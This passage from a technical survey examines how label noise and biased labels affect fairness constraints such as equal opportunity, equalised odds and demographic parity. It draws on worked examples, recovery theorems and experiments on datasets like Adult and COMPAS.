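Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two sets of invented counts. The table gives the observed labels in Example 2, discussed earlier, for each of the four combinations of the two features. The labels are clean in Group A and noisy in Group B.

| Features | Group A: positive / negative labels | Group B: positive / negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 / 100 | 75 / 225 |
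| (0,1) | 0 / 100 | 75 / 25 |
| (1,0) | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
| (1,1) | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |

A quarter of the labels in each of B's cells are wrong, so everyone in B is truly positive except those in cell (0,0). In A, however, people in cell (0,1) are truly negative, so a group-blind rule must be wrong about that cell in one group or the other, even with perfect labels.

Equal opportunity on the observed labels requires the two groups' measured TPRs to be equal. Each of the two lower cells holds half of A's positive labels, while each of the four cells holds a quarter of B's, so the TPRs are equal only if the rule flags as many upper cells as lower ones. Flagging no cells or all four matches 500 of the 1,000 observed labels. The best rule flags (0,1) and one lower cell, which matches 600. Wang and colleagues choose (1,1) as the lower cell. Random mixtures of rules do no better.

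| Cells flagged | Observed labels matched | Measured TPR, A / B | True TPR, A / B | True FPR, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (1,1): best without a constraint | 800 | 100% / 50% | 100% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| (0,1) and (1,1): best with the constraint | 600 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 67% | 50% / 0% |
| All except (0,0) | 750 | 100% / 75% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 0% |

The true gap in TPR narrows only because A's true TPR falls. B's true TPR does not change, although different people in B now get a positive prediction. But the true gap in FPR grows from zero to 50 points, because the rule flags half of A's true negatives and none of B's.

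The constraint excludes the rule in the last row because its measured gap is 25 points. On the true labels, that rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly and classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, compared with 700 for the constrained rule.

Using a separate rule for each group reduces the damage here too. Perfect classifiers would have measured TPRs of 100% for A and 75% for B. The way to close that gap with the least loss of accuracy is to reject 50 of A's 200 positives at random. This leaves B's decisions perfect but lowers A's accuracy from 100% to 87.5%, so the noise in B's labels again harms the group with clean labels.

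Example 1 is less convincing. Group A has 100 people with correct labels, half of them positive. Group B has 400 people, also half truly positive, but 70% of its true negatives are wrongly labeled positive. Wang and colleagues present a rule with a measured TPR of 50% in each group as the best one under the constraint of equal measured TPRs. That rule matches 250 of the 500 observed labels. Predicting positive for everyone also meets the constraint, with a measured TPR of 100% in each group, and matches 390.

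Group A, whose labels are clean, gets 50% accuracy under either rule, compared with 100% for a classifier trained on A alone. This loss comes from training one rule on both groups' labels, not from the constraint. Without the constraint, the best group-blind rule would still predict positive for everyone, because even the true negatives in the pooled data have more positive labels than negative ones, 70 to 55 in each cell. With separate rules, A would have a perfect classifier and everyone in B would be predicted positive. The measured TPR would then be 100% in both groups, so the constraint would not reduce A's accuracy.

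### Which constraints survive which errors

A fairness constraint imposed on wrong labels sometimes still holds on the true ones. Liao and Naghizadeh work out when this happens for two kinds of one-sided noise. In their Proposition 1, earlier decision makers recorded some qualified people in the disadvantaged group, B, as unqualified. In Proposition 4, they recorded some unqualified people in the advantaged group, A, as qualified. In both cases the errors occur at random among people with the same true label, and the firm uses a separate cut-off for each group.

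| Constraint | Some of B's positives labeled negative | Some of A's negatives labeled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Holds: it counts accepted people and ignores labels | Holds, for the same reason |
| Equal opportunity (equal TPR) | Holds: B's positive labels are a random sample of its true positives | Fails: A's positive labels now include true negatives |
| Equal FPR | Fails: B's negative labels now include true positives | Holds: A's negative labels are a random sample of its true negatives |
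| Equalised odds | Fails in general, because of the FPR | Fails in general, because of the TPR |

If both errors occur together, only demographic parity survives.

A constraint can do harm even when it holds. In the lender's case, equal opportunity keeps the true TPRs equal by raising both cut-offs, so fewer good borrowers in each group get loans than would with correct labels. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that the firm cannot gain from such a shift. Any pair of cut-offs that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity on the biased labels was also available with the correct ones, and the firm would have chosen it if it were better. Under a constraint on FPR, the firm can either gain or lose, because some pairs of cut-offs satisfy the constraint on the biased labels but not on the correct ones.

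Of the two remaining constraints, demographic parity is the safer choice for keeping the promised kind of equality. But when few people in Group B are qualified, the same small amount of noise moves B's cut-off further under demographic parity than under equal opportunity.

Part of Proposition 4 contains a mistake. When A's unqualified people carry positive labels, both cut-offs should fall, not rise as printed, because the firm overestimates its applicants in Group A. If 30% of A's defaulters appear in the data as good borrowers, the lender under demographic parity lowers both cut-offs from 50 to 41. This time the constraint passes undeserved leniency from A to B. The mistake does not affect the table, because the reasons given there do not depend on which way the cut-offs move.

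### Equal calibration on wrong labels

This analysis does not cover calibration, the property that COMPAS's defenders cited. A score can be equally calibrated across groups on the observed labels even though the same score corresponds to different true outcome rates in different groups. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that this mismatch is nearly unavoidable when label noise depends on group.

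With two classes, the argument can start from the earlier formula for PPV. Applied to the people in a group who share a score, and solved for the true share, it gives

true share positive = (observed share positive − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are the group's flip rates. Equal calibration on the observed labels means that the observed share at each score is the same in both groups. If the flip rates differ, the formula gives a different straight line for each group, and two such lines cross at most once. So the true shares can agree at no more than one level of observed risk. A score that distinguishes at least two levels must be miscalibrated between the groups somewhere.

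The table shows the size of the error when A's labels are correct and 30% of B's are wrong in each direction.

| Share with positive labels at a given score, both groups | 35% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share positive, Group A | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| True share positive, Group B | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |

For Group B, the score overstates low risks and understates high ones. The noise in B again limits the scores the developer can give A. The share of positive labels in B always lies between 30% and 70%, however well the features predict the true outcome. Any score that members of both groups receive must therefore stay within that range for A as well. To assign a 95% risk to someone in A, the developer has to use a score that nobody in B can get.

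Zhang and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes and say in their abstract that miscalibration "necessarily" follows. They later allow for exceptions in which the difference between the groups' error rates happens to cancel out. With two classes, this requires the observed share to be the same at every score, so the score is uninformative about the observed labels. If the flip rates are the same in both groups, though, equal calibration on the observed labels carries over to the true ones.

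This kind of miscalibration does not require a constraint. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary training already tends to produce scores that are equally calibrated across groups on the training labels, so adding a calibration constraint mostly enforces a property the scores would have had anyway. The proof assumes that errors are random given the group and the true label, so it does not cover errors that also depend on a person's features.

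### Errors placed where they do most damage

The results so far assume the errors are random in some way. Another line of work assumes an adversary controls a randomly chosen fraction α of the training records and can change their features, labels and group membership at will. This model covers more than label noise, and few real errors are so well targeted, but its results show how much damage a constraint could allow in the worst case.

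*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that an adversary who corrupts the training data can sometimes force any learning algorithm to return an unfair classifier, however much data it has. The excess unfairness is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group. This unfairness can occur even in a classifier with the best possible accuracy, which makes it hard to notice. The result holds for demographic parity and equal opportunity.

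Small groups are vulnerable because a few records have a large effect on their rates. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, show that the adversary can change a group's measured rate of positive predictions by at most

α / ((1 − α) × r + α)

where r is the group's share of the population. If the adversary controls 1% of the records, the limit is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, but 17 points for one that makes up a twentieth.

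Blum and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Konstantinov and Lampert because they let the developer add randomness. Their classifiers usually follow an ordinary rule but sometimes ignore it and predict positive with a fixed probability. Each group can have its own settings. The worst-case loss of accuracy then depends on the constraint.

| Constraint | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
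| None, demographic parity or calibration | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalised odds or predictive parity | Can be large however small α is |

The differences follow from a simple calculation. Under demographic parity, the developer can cancel a shift of about α/r in the smaller group's rate by changing that share of the decisions about that group. The group makes up a fraction r of the population, so this changes about α of all decisions.

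Under equal opportunity, the adversary can give positive labels to people in the smaller group who look like clear negatives. The developer can then equalise the measured TPRs either by flagging people in the smaller group almost indiscriminately, which lowers accuracy by up to r, or by lowering the larger group's TPR by about α/r. The smaller of these two losses is greatest when they are equal, at r = √α. With 1% of records corrupted, this worst case occurs when the smaller group is about 10% of the population, and the loss is also of the order of 10%.

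Equalised odds blocks the first of these escapes, because flagging the smaller group indiscriminately also raises its FPR. Suppose the group makes up 1% of the population and the adversary controls 1% of the records. For every real member of the group, the adversary can insert a copy with the opposite label. The group's labels are then unrelated to its features, so any classifier's measured TPR in the group equals its measured FPR. To satisfy equalised odds, the developer must give the other 99% of people a classifier no better than chance.

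## Proofs that a constraint can undo biased labels

A constraint that ties two groups together can also correct for label errors, because accurate labels for one group can improve decisions about the other. Blum and Stangl prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, training on biased labels with an equal opportunity constraint gives exactly the classifier that the true labels would have given. The developer does not need to know how many labels are wrong. The result covers only errors in which some of a disadvantaged group's true positives are labeled negative.

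### The model and its conditions

Blum and Stangl model cases such as a hiring manager who underrates good candidates from one group. The labels are correct for group A but biased for group B, which makes up a share r of the population. The developer may use a separate rule for each group, and the best classifier is the pair of rules with the highest accuracy on the true labels. The data are generated in three steps.

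1. The best classifier puts a share p of each group above a boundary, where it predicts positive, and everyone else below it.
2. Each person's true label differs from that prediction with probability η, the natural error rate, which is less than one half. People above the boundary are therefore positive with probability 1 − η, and people below it with probability η. The features cannot predict any better than this.
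3. A random share ν of B's true positives get a negative label. Blum and Stangl call this labeling bias.

They also allow for under-representation bias, in which the data include only a share β₊ of B's truly positive examples and a share β₋ of its truly negative ones.

Since p and η are the same in both groups, so are the base rates. With unlimited data, the most accurate classifier on the biased labels that satisfies equal opportunity on those labels is the best classifier, provided that

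(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₊ × (1 − 2ν) − η × β₋] > 0

(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₋ − η × β₊ × (1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper condition ensures that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the biased labels than rejecting everyone would, and the lower condition ensures that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. If the upper condition fails, the constrained classifier rejects everyone in both groups. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

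When nobody is missing from the data, the lower condition always holds and the upper one simplifies to

r × ν < (1 − 2η) / (2 × (1 − η))

Without a constraint, the developer finds the best rule for B only if ν itself is below the right-hand side. The constraint replaces ν with r × ν, as if B's errors were spread over the whole population. The table shows how many of B's positives can be mislabeled while the developer still finds the best classifier.

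| Natural error rate | No constraint | Equal opportunity, B is half the population | B is a quarter | B is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 89% | any share below 100% | any share below 100% |
| 33% | 25% | 50% | any share below 100% | any share below 100% |
| 40% | 17% | 33% | 67% | any share below 100% |

### An example

Suppose Group A has 900 people and Group B has 300, with half of each group above the boundary and a natural error rate of one third. In B, 100 of the 150 people above the boundary are truly positive, as are 50 of the 150 below it. Once ν exceeds one quarter, fewer than half of the people above the boundary in B have a positive label.

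If ν is 40%, B now has 60 positive and 90 negative labels above the boundary, and 30 positive and 120 negative labels below it. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Errors on observed labels, A / B | Measured TPR, A / B | Errors on true labels, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 300 / 120 | 67% / 67% | 400 |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 300 / 90 | 67% / 0% | 450 |
| Reject everyone | 450 / 90 | 0% / 0% | 600 |
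| Accept everyone | 450 / 210 | 100% / 100% | 600 |

An unconstrained developer rejects all of B because this makes the fewest errors on the observed labels. Under equal opportunity, the developer could reject all of B only by rejecting all of A too, which would avoid 30 errors in B but add 150 in A.

The best classifier passes the constraint because random one-sided errors don't change its TPR. It flags 60 of B's 90 positive labels, the same proportion as 100 of B's 150 truly positive members. The rest of the proof shows that no other permitted rule does better. Any pair of rules with equal measured TPRs makes at least as many observed errors as some mixture of the best classifier with either rejecting everyone or accepting everyone. A mixture's error count lies between those of the two rules it mixes, so the proof only needs to compare the best classifier with rejecting everyone and accepting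 everyone.

This protection fails when Group B is large. Suppose each group has 300 people and 60% of B's positives are mislabeled. The best classifier makes 230 errors on the observed labels, while rejecting everyone makes 210. The constrained developer therefore rejects everyone, and accuracy in Group A falls from 67% to 50%. B gains nothing, since an unconstrained developer would also have rejected all of B. The true TPR gap falls from 67 points to zero, but only because nobody in either group gets a positive decision.

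### Why other constraints recover less

The developer can choose the best classifier only if it satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Whether it does depends on the constraint and the kind of bias.

| Constraint | Some of B's positives labeled negative | Some of B's positives missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Best classifier allowed | Best classifier allowed |
| Equalised odds | Excluded | Allowed |
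| Demographic parity | Allowed | Excluded |

Equalised odds fails under labeling bias because the mislabeled positives raise B's measured FPR. In the example with 1,200 people, the best classifier has a measured FPR of 33% in A and 43% in B. The most accurate way to equalise both rates is to keep the best rule for B and make A's rule worse, rejecting about 10% of the people above A's boundary and accepting 19% of those below it. Accuracy in A drops from 67% to 62%. Overall accuracy is still slightly higher than without a constraint, at 63% instead of 62.5%, because B gains more than A loses.

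If positives are missing at random instead, the remaining positives and the negatives are still representative, so the best classifier satisfies equalised odds. It fails demographic parity, because the data contains too few people from B above the boundary. Blum and Stangl give an example in which there is no natural error, half of B is above the boundary, and half of B's positives are missing. Only a third of the people from B in the data are then above the boundary, so the developer has to accept some who are truly negative to match A's rate of positive predictions.

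Blum and Stangl are too pessimistic when they write that demographic parity has similar limitations under labeling bias. Demographic parity does not use labels, so label bias leaves a model's measured gap correct. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves this and shows that selection bias (missing people) does distort the gap. In the example, demographic parity also forces a developer who rejects all of B to reject all of A, and leads to the best classifier. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions for recovery under demographic parity, which reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity when nobody is missing. Their conditions for missing people are less reliable, because they also hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample. These would be correct if the mix of people in B's data stayed the same, but leaving out positives changes it.

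Without a constraint, missing people do less damage than wrong labels, because a mislabeled positive is not only lost but also counted as a negative. At a natural error rate of one third, an unconstrained developer can still find the best rule when up to half of B's positives are missing, but only when up to a quarter are mislabeled. Ceccon and colleagues also found in experiments that label bias affected fairness considerably more than under-representation did. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study training data in which some groups are under-represented. They too find that a constraint can either lead to the best classifier or do harm, and they derive the conditions under which it recovers that classifier.

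### Why the direction of the errors matters

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who show that constraints can do harm when only one group's labels are noisy. The two studies differ in the direction of the label errors. Wang and colleagues' Example 1 turns negatives into positives, and their Theorem 1 has errors in both directions. They explain the difference by saying that Blum and Stangl studied noise that is uniform across groups, but in Blum and Stangl's model all the errors fall on Group B, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in Example 1.

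The table shows the effect of direction in the same population of 900 and 300 people, with a separate rule for each group. It gives B's results on true labels when the developer minimises errors on the observed labels. In every row, A keeps its best rule, with a TPR and an accuracy of 67%.

| Errors in B's labels | B's accuracy, no constraint / equal opportunity | B's true TPR, no constraint / equal opportunity |
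|---|---|---|
| 20% of positives labeled negative | 67% / 67% | 67% / 67% |
| 40% of positives labeled negative | 50% / 67% | 0% / 67% |
| 20% of negatives labeled positive | 67% / 64% | 67% / 71% |
| 40% of negatives labeled positive | 50% / 63% | 100% / 74% |
| 20% wrong in each direction | 67% / 64% | 67% / 72% |
| 40% wrong in each direction | 67% / 62% | 67% / 76% |

When label errors turn positives into negatives, equal opportunity either changes nothing or restores the best classifier. When errors go both ways at equal rates, the constraint can only do harm in this population, because it excludes the best classifier, which the developer already has without it. When errors turn negatives into positives, the constraint also excludes the best classifier, but its effect depends on the amount of noise. If there are few errors, it lowers accuracy for B and creates a true gap. If there are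 many, the unconstrained developer accepts everyone in B, and the constraint corrects most of that mistake.

The harm in the table falls on B, whereas Wang and colleagues show harm to the clean group. Recovery is harder in their setting because their classifiers apply one rule to everyone and, in their Example 1, the noisy group is four times the size of the clean one.

Swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout the theorem and its proof shows that equal FPRs can undo errors in which some of B's negatives get a positive label. A developer who knows the direction of the errors can therefore choose a suitable constraint, such as equal TPRs for missed arrests or equal FPRs for false diagnoses.

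### How far the assumptions can bend

Sharma and Deshpande give a different proof that shows why the recovery is exact. Random label errors change the share of positive labels at each level of risk, but not the order of people within a group. The best constrained rule is therefore still a cut-off on true risk, and the bias can only move that cut-off. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone's true chance of being positive is either η or 1 − η. Any cut-off between those two values gives the same decisions, so its exact position between them does not matter.

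Real risks have no such empty band, which is why the equal opportunity constraint gave the lender in the earlier example a cut-off of 59 for both groups instead of the correct 50.

Sharma and Deshpande extend the exact result in several ways.

- The natural error rate can vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some limit δ below one half. The same inequalities then apply with δ in place of η.
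- For any distribution of risk, the developer can use a classifier that declines to decide when a person's chance of being positive lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the best classifier of this type satisfies equal opportunity among the people it does decide about, the constrained classifier trained on biased data agrees with it on all of them.
- The developer can be limited to any set of rules, such as linear ones, if the best rule in the set is fair and robust. Robust means that it stays the best when the label probabilities shift by a small amount, set by a number ε. With nobody missing, the condition becomes r × ν ≤ ε. For a group that makes up a fifth of the population and an ε of 0.05, up to a quarter of its positives can be mislabeled.

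With δ at one third, the lender would decline to decide on anyone with a score between 33 and 67 and refer them to a human. The shared cut-off of 59 lies inside that range, so label bias does not affect any of the remaining decisions.

The extension to varying error rates needs an assumption that Sharma and Deshpande do not state. They assume equal base rates and conclude that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity, but this does not follow. Suppose the best classifier predicts positive for half of each group, and 30% of its predictions are wrong in group A and 10% in group B, with the same error rate for positive and negative predictions within each group. Both base rates are then 50%, but the true positive rates are 70% in A and 90% in B. Equal opportunity would exclude this classifier even if every label were correct. The missing assumption is a serious restriction because, in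 practice, features often predict outcomes less well for one group than for another.

Sharma and Deshpande also consider bias that repeats over time. Suppose 10% of B's remaining positive labels turn negative in each round, B is half the population and the natural error rate is one third. Blum and Stangl's condition then requires that fewer than 50% of B's positives be mislabeled. After six rounds 47% are mislabeled, and after seven 52% are, and the constrained developer starts rejecting everyone.

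### When base rates really differ

All these theorems require the best classifier to be fair on the true labels. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal base rates by pointing to alleged crimes that occur at similar rates in different groups but lead to very different arrest rates. For other outcomes, the true base rates may differ.

Suppose that in the example of 1,200 people, only a quarter of B is above the boundary instead of half. The best classifier now has a TPR of 67% in A but 40% in B. Even with perfect labels, equal opportunity forces the developer to accept 100 of the 225 people below B's boundary, which lowers accuracy in B from 67% to 56%. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* makes the same point about equalised odds.

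Now suppose 30% of B's positives get a negative label. An unconstrained developer rejects everyone in B and classifies 58% of them correctly. The constrained developer makes the same decisions as with perfect labels and classifies 56% correctly. So the constraint closes a true TPR gap of 67 points but slightly lowers accuracy for the group it is meant to help.

The developer cannot tell from the share of positive labels which situation applies. Here, 29% of B and 50% of A have a positive label. The figures would be the same if the base rates were equal and 42% of B's positives were mislabeled, in which case the constraint would recover the best classifier.

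### When the errors are not random

The recovery theorem also depends on the errors being random among B's positives. In the original example with equal base rates, 60 of B's 150 positives had a negative label, 40 from above the boundary and 20 from below. Suppose all 60 came from above it, because the manager underrated only the strongest candidates. Then only 40 of the 150 people above B's boundary have positive labels, compared with 50 of the 150 below it. The best classifier's measured TPR in B falls to 44%, so equal opportunity excludes it. The developer instead accepts everyone below B's boundary and only a quarter of those above. This rule classifies 37.5% of Group B correctly, compared with 50% without the constraint.

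Errors can do the most damage when an adversary chooses them. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that an adversary who controls a share α of the records can force an unfair result. Their proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare types of people. Each population has its own best classifier, which is fairer there than the other population's classifier. The adversary inserts records of the rare types with the group and label reversed, until both populations produce identical training data. A learner that has to return one of the two classifiers will then choose the wrong one at least half the time in one of the populations.

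They use this construction to show that the gap in positive predictions can exceed the best classifier's by at least α / (2P), up to a maximum of 100 points, where P is the smaller group's share of the population. With 1% of records corrupted, this minimum excess is 5 points if the smaller group is a tenth of the population and 50 points if it is a hundredth.

The guarantees that Blum and colleagues obtain from randomised decisions cover only accuracy, so they do not limit this unfairness. They compare the classifier's accuracy on the true data with the best possible, but require fairness only on the corrupted data. For a group that makes up 5% of the population and is half positive, their formula allows 1% corruption to shift the measured true positive rate by up to 29 percentage points. A classifier that looks perfectly fair on the corrupted data could therefore have a true gap of about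 that size. Blum and colleagues suggest that future work study adversaries with less freedom, to connect these results with those of Blum and Stangl.

In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) bound true unfairness when an adversary chooses which records to alter. Their main results cover changes to people's recorded group, and they extend these results to changes in labels and features. For demographic parity, their method requires a known minimum λ. The members of each group who get a positive prediction from the best fair classifier must make up at least a share λ of the whole population. The method then allows only classifiers that roughly meet this minimum in the corrupted data. If the adversary alters a share η of the records, the trained classifier's accuracy is within 2η of the best fair classifier's, and its shortfall in fairness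 is at most proportional to η / λ. They prove that without such a minimum, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee of both accuracy and fairness.

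## Experiments that add known errors to training labels

The theorems describe idealised populations. To see what happens on real records, researchers add errors to the labels in a public dataset, so they know exactly which labels they have changed. Most of these experiments compare a constrained classifier trained on the altered labels with one trained on the original labels, which shows whether errors weaken the constraint. Few also train an unconstrained classifier on the same altered labels, which is needed to find out whether the constraint itself does harm.

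### The design and its limits

In a complete experiment, researchers split the records into a training set and a test set, flip labels only in the training set, and train one classifier with a fairness constraint and one without. They then compare the two classifiers on the test set's original labels.

The test labels must stay unchanged, because errors in them distort the measured accuracy and fairness. Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in four datasets before splitting the data into training and test sets, so their test labels contained the same kind of errors. They trained three classifiers without fairness constraints. Accuracy fell as noise increased on every dataset except COMPAS, but the average of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate stayed level or shrank. Vargas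 and Delgadillo warn that classifiers may appear fair by this measure when they are not.

Label noise can shrink the measured gaps between groups even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose half of each group is truly positive and the labels are wrong equally often in both directions. The measured gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are then each a weighted average of the true TPR gap and the true FPR gap. If one group has the higher TPR and the other has the higher FPR, the two true gaps partly cancel in each average.

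The other limit is that the labels researchers treat as correct may themselves contain errors. Liao and Naghizadeh acknowledge that their datasets probably do, and argue that some findings still hold if those errors are of the same kind as the added ones. For example, if a dataset already records 20% of true positives as negative, and researchers flip 30% of the remaining positives at random, the result is the same as flipping 44% of the true positives. If a test set's only errors are true positives recorded as negative at random, it still gives the correct TPR, as the conversion formulas show, but not the correct FPR. If the existing errors go in both directions or depend on people's features, both rates can be wrong. In the rest of this section, "true" gaps are gaps measured on the original labels.

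### Equal opportunity on Adult

In the Adult data, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's positive labels and 30% of their negative labels, and left men's labels unchanged. They then trained one classifier without constraints and used the reductions method to train another that had to satisfy equal opportunity. They evaluated both classifiers on the original labels.

| | Unconstrained, women / men | Constrained, women / men |
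|---|---|---|
| TPR | 97.1% / 92.4% | 96.4% / 98.3% |
| FPR | 53.4% / 46.8% | 78.1% / 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% / 80.4% | 88.3% / 73.0% |

These figures are consistent only if "positive" means an income of at most $50,000, the reverse of the usual convention. They imply that 89% of women and 69% of men are positive, which matches the shares of each group with low incomes. A false positive is therefore a high earner whom the classifier classifies as a low earner. The unconstrained classifier correctly identified 53% of high-earning men and 47% of high-earning women, while the constrained one identified 16% of the men and 22% of the women.

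This is a large loss of accuracy, and it is worse for men, whose labels were correct. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right for 89% of women and 69% of men. The constrained classifier did slightly worse than that for women and only about 4 percentage points better for men.

The TPR gap, however, shrank from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the FPR gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.2. Both gaps changed direction, so men now had the higher rates. Only the accuracy gap widened, from 11 points to 15.

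Wang and colleagues present the result as a real-world counterpart of their Theorem 1, under which a group-blind classifier must be uninformative if its measured TPRs are equal in two identical groups. But the theorem's effect depends on a, the share of positive labels that are wrong, and a is only 5% for these women because so many of them are truly positive. For identical groups, a tolerance of 2 points (which Wang and colleagues use for Adult elsewhere) would still allow TPR and FPR to differ by 40 points. The constrained classifier's TPR and FPR differ by only 18 points for women and 14 for men.

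The conversion formulas give the unconstrained classifier measured TPRs of 94.9% for women and 92.4% for men, a gap of 2.5 points that a small adjustment could have closed. They give the constrained classifier 95.5% and 98.3%, a gap of 2.7 points, so the constraint did not reduce even the gap it was supposed to control when applied to new people. Something in the training procedure, and not just the logic of the constraint, probably contributed to the collapse.

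### Constrained training on clean and noisy labels

In a larger set of experiments, Wang and colleagues imposed equalised odds and compared training on the original labels with training on noisy ones. "Violation" in the table is the largest difference between any two groups in either TPR or FPR, measured on the original labels.

| Dataset and number of groups | Violation, clean / noisy training labels | Accuracy, clean / noisy training labels |
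|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 | 0.47% / 8.36% | 83.8% / 76.1% |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 | 2.27% / 2.98% | 65.2% / 60.7% |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 | 5.89% / 12.93% | 66.0% / 53.7% |
| COMPAS violent offences, 4 | 0.37% / 7.16% | 60.2% / 52.2% |
| German Credit, 2 | 0.68% / 2.68% | 74.5% / 70.5% |
| Law School, 2 | 0.60% / 2.74% | 90.7% / 90.2% |

Noisy labels made the constraint less effective on every dataset, though the change for COMPAS with two groups is within the variation between runs. The noise was very heavy. In Adult, Wang and colleagues flipped 55% of positive labels and 35% of negative labels for men, and 15% and 45% for women. Labels carry no information when a group's two rates add up to 100%, and the rates for men add up to 90%. Every group had errors, so these experiments don't measure harm to a group with clean labels.

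They also lack an unconstrained classifier for comparison. A violation of 8.36% on Adult means the constraint missed its target, but whether it did harm depends on the violation that ordinary training on the same labels would have produced. If that were 20%, the constraint would have helped considerably, and if it were 5%, the constraint would have made the violation worse.

A second experiment on Adult varied the amount of noise. As in the equal opportunity test, only women's labels contained errors, equally in both directions.

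| Share of women's labels flipped | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0.5% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 83.2% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 79.6% |

Accuracy falls steadily, but the violation does not rise steadily. Most of the damage to fairness appears with the first 10% of errors.

The column for 30% uses the same noise as the equal opportunity test, which did include an unconstrained classifier. That classifier's larger gap was 6.5 points, and its overall accuracy was about 84% when the groups are weighted by size (roughly two-thirds of the people in Adult are men). Under equalised odds the figures were 7.2 points and 81.4%, so the unconstrained classifier did slightly better on both. The accuracy difference is probably real, but the 0.7-point difference in the gap means little because the violation on Adult varied by 1.4 points (one standard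 deviation) between runs in the main experiment.

The comparison also shows that the collapse under equal opportunity was unusual. With the same noise, overall accuracy was about 78% under equal opportunity, lower than under equalised odds, even though equalised odds is the more demanding constraint.

### Are constrained classifiers "more prejudiced"?

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) claim in the abstract of *Fair Classification with Instance-dependent Label Noise* that label noise makes fairness-aware algorithms "even more prejudiced than fairness-unaware ones". Unlike most researchers in this area, they compare classifiers with and without fairness constraints trained on the same noisy labels.

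Wu and colleagues' fairness score is the lower group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the higher group's, so 100 means equal rates. It is a version of demographic parity, so label errors can't distort it. A perfect predictor on Adult would score about 36, because about 11% of women and 31% of men have high incomes. They also used Bank, a dataset whose label is whether a client took out a term deposit, and compared men and women in both datasets. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over five runs.

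| Test | Noise | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first test | Uniform, 30% | 28.9 ± 4.1 | 28.4 ± 4.3 |
| | Uniform, 40% | 32.0 ± 6.2 | 31.4 ± 7.4 |
| | Instance-dependent, 30% | 25.9 ± 5.5 | 24.2 ± 6.1 |
| | Instance-dependent, 40% | 26.4 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 9.9 |
| Adult, second test | Instance-dependent, 10% | 14.2 ± 5.5 | 30.1 ± 7.2 |
| | Instance-dependent, 20% | 21.2 ± 6.9 | 32.9 ± 5.9 |
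| | Instance-dependent, 30% | 25.9 ± 5.1 | 35.1 ± 5.5 |
| | Instance-dependent, 40% | 34.5 ± 6.1 | 40.4 ± 5.0 |
| Bank | Instance-dependent, 10% | 35.5 ± 15.3 | 43.1 ± 21.7 |
| | Instance-dependent, 20% | 19.5 ± 5.6 | 18.7 ± 5.3 |
| | Instance-dependent, 30% | 18.5 ± 6.0 | 18.5 ± 5.7 |
| | Instance-dependent, 40% | 17.8 ± 5.6 | 17.9 ± 5.5 |

The claim rests on the first four rows. The constrained classifier scored lower in all of them, but only by 0.5 to 1.8 points, with standard deviations from 4 to 10, so the differences could easily be chance. The first test does establish that the constrained classifier was less accurate, by about 3 points at each noise level, with standard deviations below half a point. There was no visible gain in fairness.

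In the second Adult test, the constrained classifier was fairer at every noise level, by 6 to 16 points. Part of this improvement may come from removing gender, which only the unconstrained classifier could use as a feature. Both classifiers were also less accurate (50% to 72%) than predicting a low income for everyone in Adult, which gives about 75%. On Bank, the two classifiers were almost equally fair from 20% noise upwards, and at 10% the results varied too much between runs to separate them.

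The evidence therefore shows that a demographic parity constraint can fail to help when labels are noisy, but it does not support the stronger claim in the abstract. Wu and colleagues also did not direct the errors at one group, so their experiments do not test the theorems about group-dependent noise.

### Errors against the disadvantaged group

Liao and Naghizadeh come closest to testing the recovery theorems on real data. They flip positive labels in the disadvantaged group, train models under several fairness constraints, and check whether each constraint still holds on the original labels.

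Liao and Naghizadeh's first dataset, the American credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro used, gives the share of people who repay at each score, separately by race. They treat these shares as correct and lower those for black applicants by a fixed proportion, as in their theoretical model. They assume that a bad loan costs the lender ten times what a good one earns, and they allow a gap of 1 point between groups.

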